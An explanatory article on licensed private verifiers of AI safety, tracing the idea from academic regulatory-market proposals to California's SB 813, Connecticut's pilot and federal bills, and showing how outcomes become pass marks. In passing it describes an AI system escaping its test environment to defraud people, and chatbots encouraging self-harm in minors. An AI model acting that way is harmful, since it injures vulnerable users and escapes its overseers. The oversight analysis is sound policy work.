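# Independent verification organizations for AI: licensed private certifiers working to government-set safety outcomes

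## What independent verification organizations are and where the idea came from

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check whether AI developers or their systems meet safety standards. Officials decide what results they want, and the IVO works out how to test for them. Until 2025 the idea appeared mostly in academic papers. It is now in California's SB 813, a Connecticut pilot program and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, though the three versions differ sharply.

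Fathom, the American nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation, illustrates the model in *IVOs in Action* with chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves. Suppose a state wants to prevent this. It sets an outcome: a chatbot open to minors must almost never encourage self-harm, however long the conversation runs. The state does not prescribe how to build or test the chatbot. It licenses several verifiers after checking their expertise and their independence from the industry. A developer picks one, pays its fee and gives it access to the system. The verifier certifies the chatbot if the test results satisfy it. The developer can show the certificate to schools, parents and insurers, and if a family later sues, the certificate helps the developer in court. The state supervises the verifiers and can withdraw a verifier's license for careless work.

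A license here is permission to act as a verifier; California's law calls it "designation" and Connecticut's "approval". The help in court concerns torts, wrongs for which an injured person can sue for money. Many tort suits allege negligence, meaning that someone got hurt because the defendant did not take reasonable care. Reasonable care is roughly what a sensible company would have done in the same position. Courts decide this case by case and after the harm, so a developer with a new kind of product can hardly know in advance how much care a court will require.

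How much a certificate helps a developer depends on the statute. An affirmative defense defeats the claim if the developer proves it, even when the plaintiff's facts are true. A rebuttable presumption is weaker because the court assumes the developer took reasonable care but lets the injured person disprove it.

### The problem the model is meant to solve

Proponents object to the alternatives on the grounds that government cannot keep up with the technology and industry should not evaluate itself. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* starts from both objections. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, state them more carefully in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

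They call the first problem a technical deficit. Statutes and regulations are text, and text works best on things a designer fully controls. A machine-learning model's behavior comes out of its training, so a legislature cannot simply order the programmers to leave the bad behavior out. Good tests also change quickly. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes the organization's February 2026 workshop, where panelists pointed out that typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge hundreds of turns into a conversation. A law that had required the short test would now be mandating one that can miss those failures.

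The second problem is a democratic deficit. If lawmakers leave the details to industry, industry also decides how much discrimination, or how much danger to strangers, is acceptable in exchange for a more useful product. Hadfield and Clark regard those as political choices that belong to people whom voters can hold to account. Under their proposal, government therefore sets the goals and leaves the choice of methods to others.

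A government that lacks the expertise to write technical rules must still have enough to tell a good verifier from a bad one. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to build that expertise, which a licensing law does not supply by itself.

### Regulatory markets

The underlying scheme comes from Hadfield's 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, which dealt with regulating a global economy. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), first released in December 2019 when Clark worked at OpenAI, applied it to AI. In a regulatory market, government sets the outcomes and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. Regulators compete on cost and efficiency but, at least in theory, not on leniency, because each has to show that it achieves the government's outcomes to keep its license.

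Self-driving cars are the scheme's most convincing example. The government would set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator would require its client companies to share vehicle data and use machine learning to spot driving that raises the risk of a crash. The government would then track accidents and suspend or revoke a regulator's license if its clients had too many. Clark and Hadfield wanted these private regulators to have more power than most people now imagine for an IVO, including the power to fine companies and revoke their permission to operate.

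The two hoped competition would attract investment in oversight. They noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in its 2017 fiscal year, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. The comparison is loose, since the foundation funds science rather than regulation, but it gives a sense of the gap between private and public resources. If companies had to buy oversight, a safety team inside an AI laboratory could leave, found a start-up and sell its tools to the whole industry.

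They also expected supervision to become more manageable, because an agency would watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. That would greatly reduce the agency's work in banking or hiring, but the benefit mostly disappears for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because only a few companies build them. Clark and Hadfield also noted that where only two or three companies make a given kind of AI, they are too few to support a competitive market of regulators.

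The 2023 paper, which was published in a law journal in 2026, added the argument about democracy and a worked example about the risk that a frontier AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. In the example, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which deliberately attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group then decides which companies deserve a license, based on whether their work warrants "high confidence" that attackers cannot use the model to gain new ability to produce certain toxins. The experts decide what counts as high confidence and revise that standard as they learn.

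This is a much weaker kind of outcome than self-driving car accidents, which can be counted. A government hopes never to observe a single AI-assisted biological attack, so it cannot rank verifiers by their record and has to rely on expert opinion about whether their methods are good. The term "outcome-based" is therefore least meaningful at the frontier, where the case for urgency is strongest.

Hadfield and Clark also applied the model to trade between countries. In their illustration, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups equally. Some audit the training data, some run statistical tests on the output, and one uses a jury-like panel. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A company that hires a regulator licensed in three countries can sell in all three without their governments having to agree on a common rule.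 Others have since examined whether private regulators would do their job properly under such a system, and *Both eyes open* (2023) presents a formal model of this question.

### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball, a policy writer who was then a fellow at Fathom, kept the licensed private bodies but made participation voluntary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a legislature authorize a commission to license private bodies, and developers can then apply to one of them. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards, certifies developers that meet them and audits those developers yearly. In return, certified developers get a safe harbor, which here means immunity from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. Developers that don't take part remain open to those claims. Ball sees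 the choice as a merit because it makes the new system compete with the existing tort system.

A developer loses the immunity if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The immunity never covers harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a system escapes its test environment and starts defrauding people, and it does not affect civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball also sketched a weaker version that gives full immunity only for incidents below some threshold, for example $500 million of property damage. Above the threshold, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption or no protection.

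Ball argues that tort law should give way because AI is a platform, like electricity or the telephone network, and the victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Since intelligence goes into nearly everything people do, nearly any harm might count as foreseeable to the company that sells it. Ball also distrusts the way courts would set the rules, because standards for a whole industry would depend on which case came up first and who sat on the jury.

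The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks because a phone company can do little about what callers say to each other, whereas an AI developer can often harden a model against manipulation and monitor its use for illicit requests. Ball lists both among the safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. The worry about unpredictable courts is a better argument for immunity, but it supports a clear standard of care at least as well.

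Developers may flock to the most lenient private body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission finds a body negligent, it revokes the body's license, and every developer the body covers loses its immunity, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives careful companies a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Ball admits that the penalty is blunt, and a commission might hesitate to use it for that reason.

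Ball also made a less conspicuous change to the government's role. For Hadfield and Clark, private regulation is legitimate because the government states the outcome it must achieve. Ball's commission would judge whether applicants are technically capable but would have no broad power to make rules. The private bodies would write the standards, and lawmakers could add numerical targets later, once data on actual harms had accumulated. This brings back much of the democratic deficit that government-set outcomes were meant to address.

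### Fathom and the change from MRO to IVO

Fathom took these ideas to state legislatures. Its co-founders include Andrew Freedman, its chief strategy officer, and Bri Treece, its president and a former chief operations officer of the Center for AI Safety, according to CSIS's *A Deep Dive Into IVOs with Fathom's Bri Treece*. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it accepts no donations from corporations, including frontier AI laboratories and the largest technology companies, or from foreign entities associated with "countries of concern". Its statement does not name the philanthropists. Fathom does advocacy as well as research, and it identified itself as the sponsor of SB 813 in a press release (Fathom, 2026).

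In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Freedman describes how Fathom arrived at the design. Fathom started from older cases of private rule-making, such as the North American railroads that created time zones in 1883, 35 years before the federal government made them law. It then adopted the idea of a regulatory market, and it chose tort law partly because every state has it, so a standard of care defined in one state can influence the others.

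The railroad precedent doesn't fully support Freedman's case, because every railroad gained from a shared clock and none stood to gain by cheating on it. Hadfield and Clark make a similar point about early engineering standards for screw threads and steel rails, where the public had little at stake beyond a working market. But an AI developer may well gain by skipping an expensive safety precaution. Freedman also cites polls in which 65% of voters would trust a public-private coalition to develop guardrails, compared with 50% for AI companies and 45% for the federal government. But the coalition in the question included AI companies, and verifiers are supposed to be independent of them.

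The result was the multistakeholder regulatory organization, or MRO. In Fathom's outline, a state attorney general licenses MROs, and developers can volunteer for certification. A certified developer gets an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury and property damage, unless it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The MRO can revoke a developer's certificate, and the attorney general can revoke an MRO's license. The outline follows Ball's proposal closely, but it offers an affirmative defense, which is a weaker form of protection than Ball's immunity, and it does not limit that protection to cases of misuse by customers, as Ball does.

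By mid-2025 Fathom was using the term IVOs instead of MROs, and it had also changed the model. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a government first sets goals for safety and levels of risk, and the IVOs then develop technical criteria for measuring whether a company has met them. None of the five steps in the MRO outline had government set these goals. Protection from tort suits became optional for states. Fathom has since described the legal benefit as a rebuttable presumption or as supporting evidence in litigation, and has extended the model to privacy, accessibility and other harms besides physical injury. The terminology in SB 813 changed too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes a March 2025 text about MROs, while a later California Legislature analysis uses the term IVOs.

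Mandatory verification has also returned for part of the field. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June 2026 column for the Washington Examiner, Hadfield accepted voluntary markets for everyday risks such as unreliable business software, but called catastrophic risks "too consequential to leave optional". Hadfield was endorsing the federal discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The term IVO therefore now covers both voluntary and mandatory schemes.

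A small group of people is behind the idea. Ball wrote the 2025 proposal while a fellow at Fathom, Hadfield refers to "my colleagues at Fathom", and Clark co-founded a company that the rules would cover. Their arguments may still be right, but their agreement with one another is not independent confirmation.

### Audits, outside testing and standards bodies

People also use "verification" for several other activities, and the most important one to distinguish from certification is the compliance audit. California and New York require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk from their most powerful models. A compliance audit checks whether the developer does what its framework promises, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. Under the IVO model, certification involves checking whether the system is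 safe enough by a standard that someone other than the developer has set. Hadfield compares this to crash-testing a car rather than checking whether the carmaker kept its word.

Ball has recently moved toward favoring audits. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a 2026 essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball doubts that policymakers could yet write safety standards that would improve on current practice, and wants outside experts to start by checking the laboratories' own claims. The essay describes a dispute that began within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking California's law by departing from its published policy. Without such experts, nobody had the standing to settle the matter. Ball's model is the financial auditor, whose work lets investors trust Walmart's reported income. But financial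 auditors check every company against the same accounting principles, written by a separate body. An audit of an AI developer shows much less because each developer writes its own framework.

Legislation does not always distinguish between the two. A 2026 California State Assembly analysis of SB 813 defines a "covered audit" as either a check for compliance with state law or an assessment against an advanced safety standard. State law already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the first kind could amount to a compliance audit.

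Most outside testing of AI models today is voluntary. Small organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce examine frontier models with whatever access they can negotiate. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, object that the developer still controls the terms, whether it invites the testers or pays them, and report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. These testers can be as skilled as licensed verifiers, but they have no public standard to test against, and their results have no legal consequences.

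Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write rules, mostly through committees of engineers whose employers will use those rules. Under ISO's main standard for managing AI, a business must adopt objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep records, but it decides for itself what fairness requires and how to measure it. The public cannot easily check ISO's standards because ISO sells them. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen. An IVO could still use an ISO standard as one of its tools if doing so achieved the outcome the government had set.

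## The laws and bills that use the model

Two states have put independent verification organizations into law. Connecticut added a pilot program to a broad AI act in May 2026, and California enacted SB 813 in September. Congress has not passed a similar law. Legislators rewrote California's bill several times, so people often get the law wrong. The bill began as a nearly complete version of Fathom's design, but legislators removed the special protection in court and the state commission that would have written safety standards before it passed.

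### SB 813 in 2025

State senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat and former member of Congress, introduced the bill on February 21, 2025. It called the verifiers MROs, as Fathom then did, and the attorney general would appoint them for renewable three-year terms. His office described the MROs as nonprofit panels with voluntary standards, although the text let almost any organization apply. The bill had no size threshold, so it covered every AI model or application in use in the state, from a frontier model to a small company's scheduling tool. Certification of a product gave defendants an affirmative defense against claims for injury or property damage, unless they had caused the harm intentionally.

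The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 29. Fathom and 21 individuals supported it. Every other organization on record opposed it, an unusual mix that included the California Chamber of Commerce, two technology trade groups (TechNet and Chamber of Progress), the Children's Advocacy Institute, and the Consumer Attorneys of California.

The business groups mostly objected to how the bill would work. The Chamber complained that it left terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" undefined, and that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose MROs. TechNet wanted California to work through established standards bodies such as ISO, and feared that MROs would shut industry out.

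The attorneys objected to the protection developers would get in court. They argued that a developer could already cite an MRO's standards to show it had been careful if those standards were good, and that injured people shouldn't lose their claims if the standards were poor. This argument is hard to answer, and the law California eventually passed nearly adopts it.

A group of technology and children's advocates opposed giving private bodies any regulatory power. They also noted that the bill appeared to require the attorney general to name at least one MRO even if no applicant was good enough.

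Fathom, the bill's sponsor, also had a stake in the result. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom hoped to become an MRO and estimated that only a handful of organizations had the expertise to qualify. The law it was asking for could therefore make it one of very few license holders. This doesn't make the design bad, but it gave legislators reason to want a second opinion on who should qualify.

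McNerney agreed to several amendments at the hearing. They changed the affirmative defense to a rebuttable presumption that only developers could use. The attorney general would have to write conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for MROs. The MROs would certify particular models and applications rather than whole companies. The committee then approved the bill 10–0, with three members not voting.

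On May 12 the Senate Appropriations Committee moved the bill to its suspense file, where it keeps expensive bills until it decides on them together. The committee's analysts warned of "potentially significant" costs to the Department of Justice, which would have to vet the MROs. They also expected more work for the courts, partly because they thought the presumption might encourage people to file claims they otherwise wouldn't. That reasoning seems backwards, since the presumption helped defendants. On May 23 the committee declined to advance the bill, which ended its chances for the year.

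### The state commission

On January 5, 2026, McNerney revived SB 813 with a new text that dropped the presumption and removed the attorney general from the process, which dealt with both costs the analysts had identified. A new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, inside the Government Operations Agency, would designate the verifiers, which the bill now called IVOs. The IVOs would still certify models and applications, and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. The Appropriations Committee passed this version 5–2 on January 22, and the full Senate passed it 31–7 five days later.

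TechNet now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The trade group had a point, because McNerney had removed the main benefit a developer could expect from volunteering. *SB 813* (2026), the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' briefing for the vote, again lists most of the 2025 opponents and adds the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Abundance Institute. Its section on costs still discusses the deleted presumption, so some of the listed opposition may also date from the earlier text.

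On June 16 McNerney rewrote the bill again. The commission would now have seven members, five of them chosen by the governor, and would sit in a different agency. Its main job would be to write two levels of standards. The minimum standard would set out how auditors should check whether an AI system complied with state law. The advanced standard would apply to systems that went well beyond the legal minimum, and IVOs would specialize in assessing those systems. The commission's criteria would have to cover, among other things, whether a system had reached a level of risk "that is appropriate" for its purpose, the people it affects and the harm it could do.

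This version of SB 813 came closest to the original idea of a regulatory market, because a public body would have decided what counted as safe enough. The 2025 bill had left that decision mostly to the MROs.

The bill also attracted far more support. The July 2026 analysis by the California State Assembly lists Children Now, Oakland Privacy, the Omidyar Network and the Alliance for Secure AI among the supporters. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, backed the bill because it had recommended an AI council for state government in 2024. Encode, an AI policy group, said it would support the bill if the Legislature could appoint some of the commissioners, and McNerney agreed to let it appoint two. The Consumer Attorneys and the Electronic Frontier Foundation no longer appeared among the opponents.

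Business groups continued to oppose the bill. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to oversee standards for medicine, finance, transportation and everything else that uses AI. That objection was only partly fair, because the commission had to start from existing standards and convene working groups. The Chamber's objection about procedure was stronger. The bill didn't specify whether the commission must follow California's normal rulemaking process, which includes public notice, comment and court review, so standards could have started to function as regulations without those safeguards.

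TechNet worried about a patchwork of state rules. It cited Connecticut's pilot and HB 628, an Ohio IVO bill, and predicted that developers would face several sets of "best practices" that might be technically incompatible. The Assembly's privacy committee still approved SB 813, 11–2, on July 1.

### What California enacted

The bill went to a suspense file again on August 5, this time in the Assembly. The Assembly's appropriations committee released it on August 13 by a vote of 11–3, although one essay published that month reported that the bill had failed. On August 24 McNerney deleted the commission and its two levels of standards, as shown in the successive official summaries that CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. The remaining work went back to the Government Operations Agency.

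Both houses approved the result on August 30. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records final votes of 67–6 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate. That night McNerney's office announced lower totals, 53–4 and 37–0, in *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Members probably added votes after the first count, as California's legislators often can when it doesn't change the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9. It is Chapter 179 of the year's statutes and takes effect January 1, 2027.

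The enacted text, printed in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish application requirements for IVOs, criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them. It now defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the methods for doing so. The statute sets no date for designating the first IVO, so California could meet the 2028 deadline and still have none. The 2025 version of the bill would have required the attorney general to name at least one.

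California's law also sets no safety outcomes for AI. The agency must decide what makes a good verifier, and applicants for a license must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, but nobody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make that decision. The law does mention standards "identified under this chapter", and the agency must hold working groups with AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify them, so it might eventually endorse some existing safety standards.

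The statute states that no developer has to hire an IVO, and it has no procedure for certifying a model. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could do something close to this without a new law.

Many published descriptions of the law are out of date. GovBuddy's summary, which appears above the enacted text and is labeled "verified" on September 15, still says that the law creates a commission. So does Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Gizmodo also reports that Anthropic had endorsed the legislation in August and that OpenAI announced its support a few hours before the signing.

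They could easily support the law, since it requires nothing of them. Anthropic had already asked for much more. In June 2026 it proposed requiring developers of advanced systems to hire independent evaluators, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of the largest models for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. AB 1405 covers AI auditors generally, while SB 813 applies to those with particular expertise in risk.

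California's failed attempts to require audits help explain the two laws. Early versions of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. They also removed audits from a 2025 law on companion chatbots, and Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill that had included them in an early version. The Assembly's analysts reported in July 2026 that no AI audit requirement had ever become law in the state.

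Trade associations had argued that mandatory audits were premature because AI auditing lacked settled standards and professional discipline. SB 813 and AB 1405 start to address that objection. If a later law requires audits, it can refer to auditors the state already knows. Two bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, were proposing annual audits in summer 2026. Preparing for such requirements is probably the best case for the enacted version of SB 813, though it depends on laws that California hasn't passed.

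SB 813 is the first permanent scheme, but Connecticut had enacted its pilot more than three months earlier. McNerney's office called SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Newsom was more restrained, saying in an official statement that AI demands "sustained action from every level of government," as quoted in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

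### Connecticut's pilot program

Connecticut's pilot is a small part of Senate Bill 5, an act that also regulates companion chatbots, hiring software and social media feeds. An official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) places the pilot in section 33. The state's Department of Consumer Protection will run it and may approve up to five outside organizations as verifiers. The Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut will then evaluate the program and recommend what to do next. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provision takes effect on July 1, 2027.

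The verifiers are meant to help ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. This seems narrower than the IVO model, and in some areas they would do little more than check paperwork. For hiring software, for instance, the act mostly requires employers to notify applicants and employees.

The chatbot rules are different because they describe how the product must behave. The enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill No. 5* (2026), addresses companion chatbots that encourage minors to harm other people, or that pretend to feel lonely when a young user wants to end the conversation. A verifier could test for either behavior. If the approved organizations check compliance with these rules, Connecticut's modest pilot will be closer to verifying a government-set outcome than anything in California's law. The timing would allow this, since the chatbot rules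 take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the pilot starts.

A verifier would still have to guess what some of the rules require. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that the act doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence", which chatbots must not foster in minors, or the "clinical best practices" that companies must use when a user mentions suicide.

The Senate passed the bill 32–4 on April 21, 2026, and the House passed it 131–17 on May 1 (IBTimes UK, *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*, 2026). Only Republicans voted against it, according to a news clip circulated by the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026). The state's attorney general, William Tong, praised the bill.

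Governor Ned Lamont had been the main obstacle in earlier years. A broader AI bill passed the state Senate in 2025 but failed after Lamont threatened to veto it because he was concerned it would drive technology companies away. The 2026 bill included several of the governor's own proposals, such as a "regulatory sandbox" where companies could test new products under lighter rules, according to CT Mirror. Lamont signed it in late May, and it became Public Act 26-15. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) give the signing date as May 29, while the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026) gives May 27.

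These large majorities are weak evidence of support for IVOs, because the public debate was about chatbots, children and jobs. Even the Future of Privacy Forum's detailed guide to the act leaves out the verification pilot.

### Congress and the other states

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly's summary, it would have required the largest frontier developers to each hire an IVO twice a year, and a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the IVOs.

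The IVO would check whether the developer had followed the act and whether its frontier AI framework and handling of risks were adequate. Developers would have to give the IVO unredacted documents and access to staff. The center could discipline an IVO that did poor work, and could refer problems with a developer to the US Attorney General.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in July, and Trahan revised it late in the year. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 Transformer article, reports that the revision would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. But the revision sets no binding federal safety standards, so any private verifier working under the act would have the same difficulty as in California, where the law doesn't say what level of safety to verify.

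Trahan's revised bill would not override stronger state laws, so a developer could face federal oversight as well as whatever the states require. Companies that dislike a patchwork of state laws would be disappointed, because they generally want Congress to use its power to displace those laws, known as preemption. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or either of its main rivals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act.

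The patchwork of state laws is not much of a burden yet. California's law is voluntary and doesn't define best practice, so it can hardly conflict with another state's definition. It also directs the agency to align its procedures with existing auditing standards where practicable, and to accept reports that companies have prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. The patchwork would become a real burden if several states made verification compulsory and each required its own tests.

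Illinois has moved toward outside verification without adopting the IVO model. Its legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Governor JB Pritzker indicated that he would sign it. The bill would require developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the law, including the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, but would not need a state license. The bill refers instead to "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for AI.

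The table compares the main texts that do provide for licensed verifiers, with SB 813 split into its four main versions.

| Text | Who licenses the verifiers | Voluntary or mandatory | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, spring 2025 | Attorney general | Voluntary, with protection in court | Any AI model or application | Held in committee, May 23, 2025 |
| California SB 813, January 2026 | New state commission | Voluntary | Any AI model or application | Passed the Senate 31–7, then rewritten |
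| California SB 813, June 2026 | State agency, using a seven-member commission's criteria | Voluntary | Any AI system or model, with two levels of standards | Passed an Assembly committee 11–2, then rewritten |
| California SB 813, as enacted | Government Operations Agency | Voluntary | Any AI system or model, but criteria only for verifiers | Law from January 1, 2027; criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
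| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five verifiers | Pilot program | Compliance with state AI and privacy laws | Enacted May 2026; pilot provision takes effect July 1, 2027 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Mandatory, twice a year | Large frontier developers | Discussion draft; its successor, the FRONTIER Act, has not passed |

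## How safety outcomes are set and turned into tests

A legislature that wants to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm can prescribe a method, require a process or require an outcome. Connecticut did all three in its rules for companion chatbots, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The prescribed method is that a companion must refer a user to mental health resources, including the 988 lifeline, if it detects that the user may be suicidal. The required process is that the operator must have a protocol for detecting such users with evidence-based techniques, which the operator chooses. The required outcome is that the operator may not offer minors a companion that is capable of encouraging self-harm, and the operator decides how to achieve this.

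An inspector can check the referral rule by reading transcripts, but a chatbot could give out the 988 number and then carry on a dangerous conversation. The detection rule works only as well as the protocol the operator writes. Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes how state legislatures are moving quickly on rules of this kind. Requiring detection to be "evidence-based" mostly shifts the argument to which evidence counts. A company could satisfy the referral and detection rules while its chatbot does the harm, but it couldn't satisfy the outcome rule.

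The main argument for setting outcomes is that a verifier can follow an approved methodology perfectly and still have no basis for saying whether the result is good enough. Fathom made this argument in June 2026 when it compared several federal proposals. OpenAI wanted the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set only the methodology for audits, while Anthropic and the Great American AI Act would have had the center set safety outcomes. Fathom preferred outcomes because "they fix what 'safe enough' means".

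Setting outcomes also leaves room for better tests. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, Andrew Freedman argued in a statement from Fathom that trying to write perfect, permanent rules was futile and that verifiers should be accountable for real-world results.

Companies give up some certainty under an outcome rule. A small developer that follows a prescribed method knows it has complied, but under an outcome rule it has to wait for someone to measure the result. The outcome also has to be measurable. Connecticut's rule about minors, read literally, doesn't meet this requirement, because no finite number of tests can show that a language model is incapable of producing a certain kind of sentence. Someone therefore has to choose a tolerable failure rate for the verifier to use.

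### From a legal outcome to a pass mark

Fathom's *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots* assigns verifiers the job of turning the safety outcome set by the state into tests. Doing so requires several decisions, and some of them matter as much as the law.

In Fathom's example, a chatbot open to teenagers must almost never encourage self-harm. The verifier first has to define the risk. Telling a teenager to go ahead obviously counts, but the verifier also has to decide whether explaining a method counts, or talking a teenager out of telling a parent.

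The verifier then needs a metric, which could be the share of replies that are harmful or the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply. If a chatbot gives a teenager one harmful reply in a 300-turn conversation, its failure rate is only 0.3% per reply, but it has still failed the teenager. The share of conversations is probably the better metric, since some failures emerge only after hundreds of turns.

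The verifier then needs a target level, such as one failure in 1,000 conversations with a distressed teenager. To test this, it might use software to play teenagers in various kinds of distress over long conversations, then ask clinicians to grade the transcripts.

The pass mark has to be set separately from the target because any test is only a sample. A chatbot with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 conversations, the most the target allows, would get through 3,000 conversations without a failure only about 5% of the time. A verifier that sees no failures in 3,000 conversations can therefore be fairly confident that the chatbot meets the target. But requiring zero failures would also reject many chatbots that meet the target. One that fails once in 2,000 conversations, half as often as the target allows, would still fail at least once during the test 78% of the time.

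A longer test is fairer. In 20,000 conversations, the target alone would permit 20 failures, but the verifier could allow only up to 12 to account for luck. A chatbot right at the limit would then pass about 4% of the time, while the one that is twice as safe would pass about 79% of the time. Allowing even fewer failures would protect more teenagers but also reject more good chatbots.

Choosing the target failure rate is the most political step in turning an outcome into a test. Stanford SPIRALS, an interdisciplinary team that has run tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots, cites an OpenAI estimate that more than a million users show suicidal intent each week. If each of them had one such conversation, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean at least a thousand failures a week. The estimate includes adults, so the number for teenagers would be lower, but still troubling. If a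 state's law says only that failures must "almost never" happen, the verifier decides how many the public should tolerate, because the phrase could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million.

Even a well-designed test of this kind measures what the chatbot writes, not the harm to people. Morrin et al. (2026) warn that similar language can reflect very different states of mind, and that real-world harm is not linearly related to what people express to a chatbot. Halving the number of bad replies might therefore prevent far more than half of the injuries, or hardly any. Morrin et al. want safety research to track how people fare after a conversation, such as their sleep and openness to contrary evidence, and to link donated transcripts to users' later health outcomes.

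Self-harm is a good case for independent verification because conversations about it are common enough for officials to catch a verifier's mistakes. Suppose chatbots certified by one verifier fail in one of every 1,000 such conversations, and those certified by another fail in three. If officials sampled 10,000 real conversations about self-harm for each verifier, they would find about 10 failures for the first and about 30 for the second. Luck would rarely produce a gap that large, so officials could reasonably ask the second verifier what its tests had missed. They would need a law giving them access to these very private conversations.

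Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with outside groups, also chose suicide and self-harm as the starting point for industry-wide guidance. Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a one-day exercise that Fathom and Transluce ran with experts in fields including mental health and tort law. The participants role-played verification for two risks, vulnerable code and material that encourages self-harm.

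Outcomes about emotional dependence are much harder to turn into tests. Fathom suggests that a state could require that companion chatbots "not produce measurable increases in user emotional dependency over time", but admits that the field has no agreed metric for this. It argues that setting the outcome creates pressure to develop one. That might work, because it gives researchers a paying customer. But limiting the requirement to "measurable" increases also creates an incentive to use bad instruments. A verifier with a crude questionnaire and a two-week study would find no measurable increase for almost any product, and officials would have trouble proving the verifier wrong until researchers agree on a metric.

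### Who decides what is acceptable

Congress and Connecticut have taken different approaches to setting safety outcomes and turning them into tests. The sponsors' July 22 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Lori Trahan later revised, would require frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

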